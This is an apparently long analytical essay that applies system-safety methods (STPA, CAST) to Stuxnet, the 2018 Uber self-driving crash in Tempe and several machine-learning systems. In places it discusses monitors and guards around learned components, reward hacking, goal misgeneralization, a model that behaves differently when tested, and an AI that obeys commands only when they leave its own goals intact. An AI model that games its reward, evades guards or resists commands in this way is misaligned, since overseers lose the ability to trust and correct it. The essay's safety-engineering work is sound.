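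The analysts knew how the attack worked before they began, and they had to assume much about the plant's design, so the study is weak evidence that an analyst would have foreseen Stuxnet. They also write that most of the centrifuges broke down, far more than Albright and colleagues found. One of their remedies is a program that simulates each operation and compares the simulation with the reported result. By their own description, operators already had a similar check, and a good forgery would pass it because the forger would report the results a healthy plant should produce. Their proposal for local checks outside the normal control loop is more promising, provided those checks measure the centrifuges directly.

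### Where the assumptions give way

Stuxnet undermined the assumption about feedback more than the other four set out for Mars Polar Lander. The attackers chose what the readings at Natanz would show, so no sensor had to fail. Even a loss may not reveal that something is wrong. Menon and Vidalis point out that a security breach can continue undetected, whereas accidents are usually visible at once. The operators were used to centrifuges breaking, so a few more breakages would have been easy to dismiss.

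Testing is also unreliable against an adversary. Stuxnet left the equipment running normally between attacks, so an inspector who came at those times could have found nothing unusual.

The remaining assumptions fit Stuxnet better. People wrote the malicious code, although they were not the plant's engineers, and specialists could read it once they had a copy. An investigator can trace the harmful command to an attacker's decision and then ask why the plant's design let the attacker give it. Removing the code should restore the original behavior, though Albright and colleagues report that Western experts doubted Iran had removed all of it.

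The method counters false feedback with independent sensing. If a gauge takes its reading straight from the machine, an attacker who controls the computer cannot change what it shows. The method counters hostile commands with limits that apply no matter who issues them. The University of Edinburgh's *Safety* slides give two examples of shared control. An industrial guillotine has a switch on each side so that it can't cut off the operator's hand. A bank requires two managers to authorize a large transfer, so it does not need to know which of them might be dishonest.

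Such limits protect the system only if the attacker cannot reach them. An earlier version of Stuxnet interfered with the plant's protection system, which acts only when the process goes wrong. Albright and colleagues left open whether other safety systems, independent of the controllers under attack, would have saved some of the centrifuges. Langner thinks people who respond to Stuxnet with antivirus software, security patches and disconnection from outside networks have misunderstood the attack. His view supports Young and Leveson's view that security is more than keeping intruders out, but it also means designers have to consider what an intruder could do to each safeguard.

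Intent also matters when combining the failure rates of safeguards. An attacker who has studied three independent defenses can disable all of them at once, so multiplying their failure rates is a poor way to estimate how safe the system is.

### Objections from security engineers

Security engineers object that STPA-Sec neglects confidentiality. A control structure shows commands and feedback, and an eavesdropper changes neither. In Yu et al.'s example of a software update for a car, the analyst will ask whether the car might accept an illegitimate request or lose a valid response, but nothing in the diagram prompts the analyst to ask who else can read the data in transit.

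A defender can reply that the method lets the analyst count a leak of private data as a loss. *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA* (Torkildson, Li and Johnsen, 2019) did this for an autonomous boat, a three-meter model of a planned ship, and still missed threats. Adding a diagram of how data moved between the boat's parts revealed five more threats than STPA-Sec alone, most of them places where messages lacked encryption. Four other security techniques, added in the same way, revealed two, one, one and none, so taking a second look probably doesn't explain the whole gain. The numbers are small and come from one team studying one boat, but they fit Yu et al.'s explanation of what the control diagram leaves out. The paper recommends using the two kinds of diagram together.

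Another complaint is that STPA-Sec gives analysts too little help in imagining deliberate harm. *Limitation and improvement of STPA-Sec for safety and security co-analysis* (Schmittner, Ma and Puschner, 2016) applies the method to the battery management system of a hybrid vehicle. According to Yu et al., one limitation it found was the lack of guidance on intentional scenarios. The usual prompts come from accident analysis, and an analyst with no security experience may write "an attacker falsifies the reading" and stop there. This weakness looks easy enough to repair. Schmittner and colleagues proposed improvements, and Torkildson's team used their additional prompts, which include tampered feedback and a manipulated control algorithm. The prompt about the algorithm describes Stuxnet better than Leveson's own scenario does.

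The objection that an adversary adapts is harder to answer. Heinz Wipf, an aviation consultant with a chapter in the same book as Leveson, uses game theory to explain the difference between safety and security. Safety has a single player, and nature does not respond to what that player does, while in security an opponent chooses a strategy with the defender in mind. For example, natural radio noise can disturb a helicopter's satellite navigation just as deliberate jamming can, but only a person jamming the signal might reduce the power to avoid detection. Wipf still thinks one framework could cover both safety and security.

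Leveson's definition of a hazard partly answers the objection. It already assumes worst-case outside conditions, which a capable opponent would try to create, so the constraint does not depend on any particular attack. The list of loss scenarios is less durable, because an opponent who learns of a repair can look for another route, and the analyst must then revisit the list.

### How far a learned component resembles an attacker

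Engineers can set a constraint on a learned component without knowing its intent, just as they can for an attacker. The clinic's door must not close on a person, whether its trained controller is collecting points, looking for yellow vests or doing something nobody has understood. Engineers can fit a rubber edge that stops the motor on contact, whatever the controller commands, without first settling whether the controller has intentions at all. Nourian and Madnick's wider definition of a hazard is also useful here, because a learned component may do something nobody asked for without breaking any limit.

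The comparison with attackers is less helpful on the question of access. Attackers usually come from outside, and defenders can try to keep them out, but designers deliberately put a learned component inside the control structure and let it issue commands. Leveson recognizes that security breaches can also start inside a system, and an insider is a closer comparison. Ordinary human operators are sometimes closer still, since they also adapt in ways their managers didn't plan, but most share at least some of the organization's aims and can explain what they were trying to do.

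Organizations manage people they trust with access by checking applicants' records, dismissing or prosecuting those who abuse their position, and holding them responsible afterwards. For a learned component, the nearest equivalent of a background check is a test, which is useful only if behavior in tests predicts behavior in use. The threat of dismissal or prosecution does not apply, because a component has no career or liberty to lose. Its developers can penalize bad behavior in training, but the penalty works by changing the component, and in a later case it changed what a model reported about its own shortcuts. The people who built and deployed the component remain responsible for it.

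Splitting control between two copies of the same model may not prevent a bad decision, because both copies may make it without the conspiracy that two bank managers would need. Ariane 5's main and backup computers ran the same conventional software and failed from the same error. An independent check should therefore come from a person, a simple mechanical limit or a program built differently.

In other respects, a learned component is easier to manage than an employee. Developers can run it through thousands of trials, withhold every permission it does not need and switch it off at any time. It may also have no aim that conflicts with theirs. Its feedback can still be unreliable if training rewarded the reading itself. The clinic door earns a point whenever something breaks its light beam, and it can break the beam by closing. If the manager uses the beam to count visitors, the count will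 be wrong, even though nobody set out to falsify it. A second light beam would not help, because the closing door could break that one too. The manager needs a measurement that played no part in training, such as a receptionist's count of the people who came in.

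## A self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian: Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a crash with an autonomous vehicle, according to *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022). The car relied on learned components that made mistakes in the seconds before the crash. Because these components had no goal that conflicted with their designers' goals, the engineering account should work for them if it works for any learned component.

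### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own automated driving system. The system did all the driving on routes mapped in advance. A lidar (a laser scanner), radars and cameras detected objects around the car. The software labeled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and predicted its path. An operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

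The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, reconstructed the crash from the car's own records. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out how the software labeled Herzberg and where it predicted she would go:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
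|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

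The software planned to steer around the pedestrian 1.5 seconds before impact. By 1.2 seconds before impact, that was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency. It then delayed braking for one second. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently.

The operator had been looking down for about five seconds. She looked up roughly one second before the impact and turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h), and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later. Macrae cites a police calculation that Herzberg needed to walk only another 64 centimeters to get clear.

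### What the software got wrong and what engineers had decided

Uber used machine learning both to classify objects and to predict their paths (Ryan et al., 2024, *What's my role?*). But engineers had written the rules for what the software did with an uncertain label. Investigators could read those rules, and the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes them in detail.

The software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's label. The sensors tracked Herzberg until the crash, but because her label kept changing, the software could not work out from her movement that she was crossing the road. The software also treated anything labeled "other" as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. It expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to travel along that lane.

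Even if the software had correctly labeled her as a pedestrian, the car might still have killed her. The software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road unless they were at a crosswalk. It could still use a person's speed to predict such a crossing, but only while the person's label stayed the same.

The engineers also defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 meters per second squared or for a sudden change in braking. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so in an emergency the software waited one second, during which it could check the danger or the operator could take over. If the permitted braking could still prevent a crash after that, the car braked as hard as the limit allowed. Otherwise it only slowed gently, even though harder braking would have made the crash less severe.

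The emergency rules also let the car's deceleration rise by only 5 meters per second squared each second, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its permitted maximum. The software recognized the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Removing the delay alone would probably have reduced the impact speed somewhat without preventing the collision.

In STAMP's terms, the software's process model was wrong until 1.2 seconds before the impact. After that, the software still misclassified the pedestrian but predicted her path correctly, and the control algorithm withheld braking. The learned components contributed to the earlier errors in the process model, but the failure to brake after that point came entirely from decisions people had made.

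It is less clear why the software never labeled Herzberg a pedestrian. In one passage, NTSB attributes this to a design that did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Here NTSB seems to confuse the label with the goal the software assigned after labeling. Elsewhere, it writes that the system could identify pedestrians but that identifying objects is hard for any automated driving system. None of NTSB's findings links the wrong labels to particular training examples.

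### The controllers around the car

*Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* (Stanton, 2019) includes a CAST analysis of the crash, published eight months before NTSB's final report. The analysis covers every level from the car to international standards bodies, but some of its facts are out of date. It describes the road as unlit, but NTSB found that the streetlights were bright enough for an operator to see Herzberg. It also says that the software called for Volvo's emergency braking, which Uber had disabled, but NTSB found that Uber's own rules held back the brakes. The CAST analysis below uses the final report's facts.

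The loss was Herzberg's death. The hazard was a car heading toward a person without slowing in time. The safety constraint was that the car must slow down or steer away whenever someone is in its path or about to enter it. The brakes and steering were at the bottom of the control structure. Uber's driving system commanded them and received feedback from the sensors. The operator could override the system at any moment by braking, steering or pressing a knob. Uber's managers trained the operators, set their rules and could watch recordings of them. Arizona decided who could test on its roads, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) set federal vehicle standards.

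Volvo's own safety system could have been another controller in the control structure. It included a collision warning and automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brakes had no way to prioritize commands if both systems issued them. These reasons were sound, but Uber did not fully replace the safeguard it removed.

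The operator had driven this route 73 times in autonomous mode. On the night of the crash, her phone streamed a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down toward it for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB calls this a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start braking and prevent the crash.

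The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's failings as contributing factors. She had broken a clear rule, and paying attention would probably have saved Herzberg. But the NTSB writes that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, and Uber had made such monitoring its main defense in an emergency. The software didn't alert her when it began holding back the brakes. An investigator using CAST would therefore give Uber's decision to rely on her at least as much weight as her inattention.

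Uber's managers had reason to doubt this defense. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy, retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Yet they checked recordings infrequently, usually after someone reported a possible violation, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings. About five months before the crash, Uber also cut each car's crew from two people to one so that it could run more cars.

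Uber trained its operators to watch for people crossing away from crosswalks, and operators met such people routinely. This knowledge did not lead Uber to change the software accordingly, much as knowledge of false leg signals had not reached the programmers of Mars Polar Lander. Uber had no safety division, and its head of operations also served as safety manager without experience in safety. Macrae adds that new software could go onto public roads without passing a defined set of track tests, and that staff had no power to halt testing over a safety concern.

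Regulators knew little about any of this. Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing with an operator on board. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that investigators learned state bodies had collected no safety information from self-driving companies. NHTSA invited companies to submit safety self-assessments but did not require them or publish any evaluation of them.

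The final report makes it hard to maintain Stanton's conclusion that the failures lay mainly in control rather than feedback. The operator received no early alert, managers seldom watched the recordings they had, and the state collected no data. Better feedback at any of these points could have prompted someone to act, though only the alert to the operator would have helped in the last two seconds.

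Stanton also applied seven other methods to the crash and preferred AcciMap, which diagrams the influences on an accident at each level of the system. Three experts, including Stanton, judged it easier and quicker to use than CAST. AcciMap also did best on a list of principles of accident causation, but the list came from AcciMap's creator, Jens Rasmussen, so the result is no surprise, as Stanton acknowledges. The comparison is stronger evidence that CAST is laborious than that AcciMap explains accidents more accurately.

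### How well the design account fits

Investigators could find most of what went wrong in Tempe by ordinary methods. The car's records showed the pedestrian's label and predicted path at each moment, so they could separate the process model from the control algorithm and trace the harmful rules to decisions by Uber's engineers. Unlike the sensors and the classifier, the operator had a stake in what investigators concluded. She told them she had been paying attention to the car's tablet, but the tablet's data contradicted her.

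Uber could also fix the design without knowing exactly why the labels were wrong. Its engineers changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changed and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. They removed the one-second delay and let the car brake hard even when braking could not prevent a crash. They worked with Volvo to keep Volvo's emergency braking on, by moving Uber's radars to another frequency and deciding which system had priority. When testing resumed in December 2018, each car again carried two people, and a camera raised an alert if the person in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds.

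Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018 and reported that the car would have braked more than four seconds before the original impact. The new software also labeled Herzberg correctly, so the simulation cannot show how much the new rules would have helped with the old labels. Uber reported no extra false alarms after removing the delay, but by then its cars were driving a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, which is little evidence of how often they would brake needlessly at 45 mph.

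The design account therefore explains this crash almost completely. It does not explain why training produced a classifier that gave a woman with a bicycle those labels in that order, but engineers did not need to know that to see that the car must behave safely when labels are unstable. They could treat the classifier like a noisy sensor and ask what the rest of the system should do when the classifier errs. This approach works as long as the component's errors are not directed at defeating the safeguards around it.

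### What engineers now ask of learned components

A classifier differs from a noisy sensor in how often it errs and in how hard its errors are to predict. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US National Academies report on physical systems such as vehicles and medical robots, gives 97.0% as the best accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of recognizing objects in photographs, and one error in a billion as a common requirement for a safety-critical system. The classifier's 3% error rate is 30 million times that requirement.

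The comparison is rough because the accuracy figure comes from a 2019 paper and many mistakes in labeling photographs would be harmless on a road. At Tempe, the software eventually predicted a collision even with the wrong label "bicycle". The committee concluded that existing machine-learning methods cannot close the gap alone, so engineers have to design a system that is safer than its learned parts. That conclusion does not depend on the exact size of the gap.

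Its first demand concerns operating conditions. Engineers usually state these as an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which they built a system. Uber limited its cars to mapped routes and speeds up to 45 mph, and excluded heavy rain and snow. The car was within these limits when it hit Herzberg. The committee instead describes the operational domain as the range of situations that the training data covers. Under that definition, engineers also have to ask whether the data includes people who cross where they should not and people who push bicycles in the dark.

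The committee writes that the specification for a learned component is its set of training examples. A careful reader could have noticed the clause missing from the document that Mars Polar Lander's programmers worked from, but no reader can check what may be millions of examples line by line for a missing kind of situation. The committee therefore asks for tools for specifying how much data a component needs and how the examples must vary.

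The second demand is an accurate estimate of error for each case. A component has calibrated uncertainty if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it correctly labels about 90% of the objects to which it assigns 90% confidence. The rest of the system can then act cautiously when confidence is low. At Tempe, the label switched repeatedly within about a second, which was a sign of uncertainty. A rule that slowed the car for any moving object with an unstable label would have responded to that sign, but it would also have caused more needless braking.

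Calibration on familiar cases does not guarantee good estimates on unfamiliar ones, so the committee also wants components to detect inputs unlike anything in their training data. Its example is a diagnostic program that should recognize when an X-ray shows a disease it was not trained on. Engineers would run an "outer loop" around the component to detect such novelties, collect data on them and retrain the system. But a novelty detector is itself built from training data, and it works only if that data varies in all the ways that matter. The committee acknowledges that nobody can check this before deployment.

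Standards have moved more slowly than these proposals. In 2019, NHTSA did not require any safety standard for automated driving or automatic emergency braking, and had not proposed a test of how well automated driving systems perform. NTSB recommended that NHTSA make companies' safety assessments compulsory and evaluate them. The National Academies committee, which looked at practice up to the end of 2024, found progress in guidance but concluded that machine learning in safety-critical systems still needed new standards, regulations and test methods. It called the work of international and European standards bodies an important first step, and warned that general rules for machine learning have to fit each industry's long-established rules, such as those for cars.

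### Why testing is not enough

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, revised in 2025, argue that testing alone cannot justify the confidence that dangerous systems need. If they are right, a manufacturer cannot skip these requirements and rely on its driving record. They define assurance as good reasons to believe that a system will cause a given harm no more than, say, once in a million demands. The usual target for state-of-the-art computer-controlled systems in safety engineering is less than one failure in a billion.

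Under a standard statistical rule, if a system passes *n* independent trials without a failure, an engineer can claim with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Supporting a claim of one failure in a billion would take about three billion faultless trials. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, and its incident records show no earlier collision with a pedestrian. Even if every trip had been a fair trial of the software, this would have supported a claim of no more than one such collision in about 17,000 trips. The trips were not fair trials, because operators could step in. The rule also assumes that a system behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested, which is reasonable for Uber's classifier but less so for some later AI models.

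Engineers of conventional systems make up for the limits of testing by understanding in near-complete detail how a system works. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for learned components, whose inner workings are opaque. They therefore put as little trust as possible in the learned component and rely instead on guards, which are separate and preferably simpler systems that monitor the component while it runs and step in if it is about to do something dangerous. Several layers of guards give defense in depth, and the last layer should be conventional engineering that people can fully analyze. They contrast this with what they call the trustworthiness perspective, which tries to establish confidence in the learned component itself through careful training and testing.

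Volvo's emergency braking was the closest thing the Tempe car had to such a guard. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg might have walked. With the system switched on, the car avoided her in 17 of them, because slowing down gave her time to get out of the way. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. These are the manufacturer's own results, and they assume perfect sensors. Volvo also said the system could avoid or soften such a collision at speeds up to 43 mph, and the real car was traveling slightly faster. But a British research center repeated the scene on a closed track at the same speed, with a moving dummy and a bicycle, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

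The proposal's weak point is perception. A guard on a car has to detect people, which is difficult without machine learning, whereas a mechanical stop on a centrifuge does not have to recognize anything. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this, and suggest protecting against guard failures with simpler or differently built systems and narrowing the conditions in which each guard has to work. Even differently built guards can share a weakness, though, since darkness can impair two cameras of different makes.

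Adding guards can also make working parts interfere with one another, which is why Uber and Volvo had switched off the emergency braking. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend STPA for finding hazards that come from drawing a system's boundary too narrowly. But they focus on failures of the learned components, because they think today's components are unreliable enough to be a significant source of failure on their own. An analyst therefore has to examine how often a learned component errs and how the rest of the system responds when it does.

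## Three machine-learning systems put through a hazard analysis

The Tempe investigators traced the flaws after someone had died, but Leveson's school wants engineers to find such flaws in advance. Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology argues in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that seven lessons from Leveson's 2012 book apply to AI. Two of them are that a reliable part can still be dangerous and that an operator's error usually reflects the conditions the operator works in.

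One of his examples is predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will happen. Even if developers remove the bias from the model, officers may still make more arrests in neighborhoods they already patrol heavily. If developers then retrain the model on those arrests, the bias returns.

In another example, Dutch authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a risk classification system. Dobbe writes that a controller needs a goal that includes safety constraints, a way to act, a way to observe the results and a model of what it controls. The Dutch system influenced decisions about families, but its model did not represent how a false accusation would affect them. Dobbe lists a proper right to contest the accusation among the missing constraints.

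In both examples, much of the remedy lies outside the model. Dobbe still warns that the lessons cannot be "straightforwardly applied", because the flexibility of AI systems makes it hard to formulate their process models and control structures.

### The charge against AI safety research

Raji and Dobbe (2024) criticize AI safety researchers for concentrating on models and neglecting the systems around them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, their workshop paper from 2020, critiques a much-cited 2016 list of five problems that can cause accidents in machine learning. They compare three of these problems with real cases.

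The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a version of IBM's Watson that was supposed to advise on cancer treatment. Privacy law made patient records unavailable, so Watson relied on official guidelines and published studies. In 2018 a new drug proved very effective against tumors with a particular mutation. US regulators approved it based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their guidelines for lung cancer, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations.

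Raji and Dobbe also discuss the Uber crash and a fatal Tesla crash in 2016. They argue that the companies were in effect testing unfinished products on public roads, so everyone should have expected the software to fail, and the important question was whether the safety measures around it worked. This is a fair reading of both crashes, but they overstate NTSB's finding when they give Uber's poor safety culture as the official cause. NTSB treated it only as a contributing factor.

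The cases provide weaker evidence about learned goals. The analysis left out two problems, reward hacking and the failure of learned behavior in new conditions, and none of the cases involves a model that competently pursued the wrong goal. So although the cases show that a sound model is not enough for safety, they cannot establish that researchers pay too much attention to what models learn.

Dobbe (2025) later made the argument more forcefully in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a response to the International AI Safety Report. That report, a review by 96 experts, lists loss of control among the malfunctions that could cause unintended harm. Dobbe objects that once developers know a malfunction can happen, it is foreseeable, and they are responsible for preventing it. This is a reasonable way to assign responsibility, but developers may foresee that a model could learn the wrong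 goal without knowing how to prevent it.

### How the study worked

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) tested how well STPA works on three kinds of machine learning. The first system, under development in the Netherlands, predicts late-onset sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in preterm infants before a clinician suspects it. It uses linear regression, a formula that adds up weighted measurements, and the clinician makes the final decision. The second, under development in Canada, uses reinforcement learning to tailor the insulin doses an artificial pancreas gives a patient with diabetes, and no person approves each dose. The third is a text-to-image model of the kind some artists use to draft video storyboards.

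Shalaleh Rismani carried out the analyses, and her co-authors reviewed them. For the sepsis warning, she relied mainly on a published paper and also met the developer. For the insulin system, she held monthly meetings with two researchers, and for the image models, she interviewed eight people and ran a workshop with 15. She drew three boundaries for each system, around stages such as preparing the data, building the model and using it, which produced nine control diagrams.

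The four steps of STPA needed only modest changes, the largest of which was to the list of losses. For the sepsis warning, the list included the death or injury of an infant, but also wasted time, damage to the physician's reputation and loss of patient privacy. For the image models, it included loss of creativity and diversity. Because people disagree about which harms from AI count, the paper advises analysts to consult regulations, the people affected and published lists of harms.

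During development, the controllers were mostly people and teams, and the things they controlled included datasets, so a decision about which measurements to include in a dataset counted as a command. The order of the controllers could also depend on a hospital's rules. The sepsis alarm controls physicians if they must act on it, but it is only feedback if they may ignore it.

PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems) is a guideline based on this experience and meant for people with no training in system safety.

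### From an infant's death to a requirement

The sepsis warning shows how the analysis proceeds. The loss is the death or injury of an infant, and the hazard is that the clinician misdiagnoses the patient. The control action is the clinician using the warning to decide whether and when to order a blood test. It becomes unsafe if, for example, the clinician orders the wrong test in response to an alarm. In one loss scenario, this happens because the clinician does not understand why the alarm went off.

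Analysts using STPA usually then derive a requirement by reversing the unsafe control action. Here, it could be that a clinician must not choose a test without knowing which measurements raised the alarm. The developers could meet this requirement by displaying those measurements beside the alarm. This is fairly easy with linear regression because the formula shows how much each measurement contributed.

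The hazard could be worded better. "The clinician misdiagnoses the patient" describes one person's mistake rather than a state of the whole system. "An infant with sepsis goes untreated" would also cover a correct diagnosis that reaches the ward too late.

The diagrams also showed gaps between teams. In the image-model case, an analyst responsible for preventing harm sent safety requirements through a product manager to the data scientists, but got no feedback from the data scientists on whether the training data met those requirements. Rismani and colleagues suggest that someone may need to approve the data's quality before the developers use it.

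### How much the benefits prove

Rismani and colleagues claim that STPA lets analysts examine the whole system, take account of social causes and harms, trace each harm to someone who can prevent it, and update the analysis as the system changes. The missing feedback in the image-model case is good evidence for the first and third claims, because nobody would have found it by inspecting the model or the dataset alone. The fourth claim rests on an argument that the diagrams can record changes in a model, its users or its developers.

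The people who developed the guideline also ran the analyses and judged the benefits. Four graduate students tried an early draft, and their comments led to clearer wording, but such a small pilot provides little evidence about whether other analysts would find the same hazards. The study also didn't compare the method with another one and, unlike the aviation regulators' trial, didn't withhold known problems to see whether the analysts would find them. It is good evidence that STPA can be applied to machine learning and identifies plausible hazards, but not that it finds the most important ones.

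The paper acknowledges other limits. The method takes time and expertise, and the analysts' values affect the result. Describing every relationship as control and feedback also leaves out much of how people influence one another and make decisions together.

### Where an unintended goal would appear

The loss scenarios in the study involve teams that do not share information, users who misunderstand a system and components that malfunction. None depends on a model pursuing an unintended goal, partly because of the choice of systems. The sepsis formula has no goal, and the image models mostly respond to one prompt at a time. Only the insulin controller acts repeatedly on its surroundings, and the authors say none of their cases involves agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and act with little supervision.

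The closest example comes from the sepsis warning, where the data team might include a variable that already reflects a clinician's suspicion, such as an order for a blood test. The model could then score well in testing by identifying infants whose doctors were already worried, but it would give no early warning. Rismani and colleagues record this as an unsafe control action by the data team. This is sensible because the team can remove the variable, but only if someone notices that it reflects the clinician's suspicion.

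The paper acknowledges that developers do not control what a model learns and sometimes do not understand it, and concludes that this limits how far an analyst can draw a system boundary around the model itself. What a model has learned only just meets STPA's test of partial control, because developers can influence it but cannot set it directly.

For a model that acts as a controller, the study suggests two places to record what it has learned. The insulin agent's map of its environment counts as its process model, and its reward model as its control algorithm. Treating the reward as the control algorithm is a mistake if the agent has learned something else. For example, an analyst who wrote down the clinic door's reward would record that the door opens for people and miss what it had learned about yellow vests.

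*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) deals with unintended goals explicitly. In its diagram, a human is the controller and the AI is part of the controlled process. An unintended goal can appear as a flaw in the human's process model when the human believes the AI pursues one goal, but training has produced another and the tests did not distinguish between them. It can also appear in the controlled process, when the AI obeys commands only if they do not interfere with its own goals.

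Suppose the developers of the insulin agent train it only on patients who eat lunch at noon. The agent learns to give a dose just before noon and earns a high reward. It then does the same for a patient who skips lunch, whose blood sugar falls dangerously low. An analyst could record this flaw in four places, each of which points to a different repair:

| Place in the analysis | What the analyst writes | Repair |
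|---|---|---|
| Developers' unsafe control action | The developers train the agent only on patients who eat at noon. | Train it on patients with irregular meals. |
| Agent's control algorithm | The agent gives a dose by the clock. | Retrain or replace the agent. |
| Doctor's process model | The doctor believes the agent responds to meals. | Test the agent on skipped meals and tell doctors the result. |
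| Process the doctor controls | The agent gives insulin that the patient does not need. | Add a dose limit that the agent cannot change. |

STPA can therefore accommodate an unintended goal, but someone has to discover it first. Someone has to think of mealtimes to write the first entry, and work out the agent's rule from its behavior or parameters to write the second. The prompts from Barrett and colleagues would give a team reason to look, but the team would still have to find out what the agent has learned. Barrett and colleagues also say that their framework does not attempt to address alignment.

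The safety constraint is easier to write. The agent must not give a dose that would make the patient's blood sugar dangerously low, whatever its reason. Enforcing it takes more knowledge because insulin keeps working for hours. A device that blocks doses only when blood sugar is already low could act too late, so its designers would still need to know about the skipped lunch.

### Taking the analysis into training

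An analyst who examines only the finished system will probably miss the cause of a flaw that arises in training. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components, most often self-driving vehicles. Of these, 29 covered only the system in operation, and two also covered its development.

Qi and colleagues propose an extension of STPA called DeepSTPA, which adds the developers and the stages of training to the control structure and also examines the layers inside the model. They tried it on an automatic emergency brake trained by reinforcement learning. One loss they considered was injury to a person. One unsafe control action was the developers supplying an incomplete reward function, for example one that left out a secondary goal. The trained controller could then give the wrong braking command.

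They also derived a written requirement from a possible fault inside the model. For each possible action, such as braking or not braking, the model estimates the total future reward it can expect, called the Q value, and chooses the action with the highest estimate. This choice is unsafe if the estimates are wrong and another action would be better. One possible cause is that the model received rewards too rarely in training to learn accurate estimates, so the requirement is to add intermediate rewards that guide the learning.

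This is a complete chain, but the repair could cause another problem. For instance, if the developers reward the car for slowing down near an obstacle, it might learn to approach obstacles to earn the reward. The developers should therefore analyze the new reward as carefully as the old one.

An analyst using DeepSTPA can account for reward hacking by recording the faulty reward as an unsafe control action by the developers. Goal misgeneralization is harder to record because the reward may be correct. The closest entry in the braking example is that the model's "generalisation ability is inadequate", which suggests a loss of skill, even though goal misgeneralization leaves the skill intact. A clearer entry would name the situations the developers left out of training.

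Qi and colleagues rated their own method, DeepSTPA, as comprehensive in finding hazards and causes, and ordinary STPA as partial. They also rated DeepSTPA as slower and more difficult, unsurprisingly, since a larger diagram contains more commands to examine. The comparison used their own ratings and did not count real flaws, so it does not show whether the additional findings justify the extra time and effort.

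*RL-STPA* (2026) also argues that engineers must reinterpret the steps of STPA for controllers trained by reinforcement learning. This seems to conflict with Rismani and colleagues' finding that the steps needed few changes, probably because the analysts examined different parts of the systems. The steps fit teams, datasets and clinicians well, but they are harder to apply to a rule that a controller learned in training.

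### Using language models to do the analysis

Hazard analysis takes a lot of work, even for simple products. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) propose having a language model do much of this work while developers make the important decisions. Their example is an app that recommends hiking trails. With the help of OpenAI's GPT-4o, they identified 20 groups of people and organizations with a stake in the app, 145 possible losses and 1,159 hazards, which they then merged into 50. Generating the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than $2.

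The speed is useful, but many of the results are trivial. One loss is a lack of personalization, and the matching hazard is that users cannot customize the app. Another hazard is that the app recommends a trail in dangerous conditions, which could kill a hiker. Hong and colleagues worked out controls for three other hazards, concerning personalization, performance monitoring and users' ability to withdraw consent. They chose these to illustrate the method, but the example shows how a long list can leave the most important decision to the developers. They also found that the analysis quickly became unmanageable.

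They treat the language model inside the app as an unreliable component that may ignore instructions or get facts wrong. This leads to useful controls, such as alerts and regular human checks, but gives analysts no particular reason to ask whether the errors serve a goal.

A language model that helps with hazard analysis can introduce hazards of its own. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an analysis tool that uses a language model, and treats the model as one of the tool's controllers. The hazards include an unlogged model call and a report that the tool emails before anyone has resolved its errors.

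### Agents that use other software

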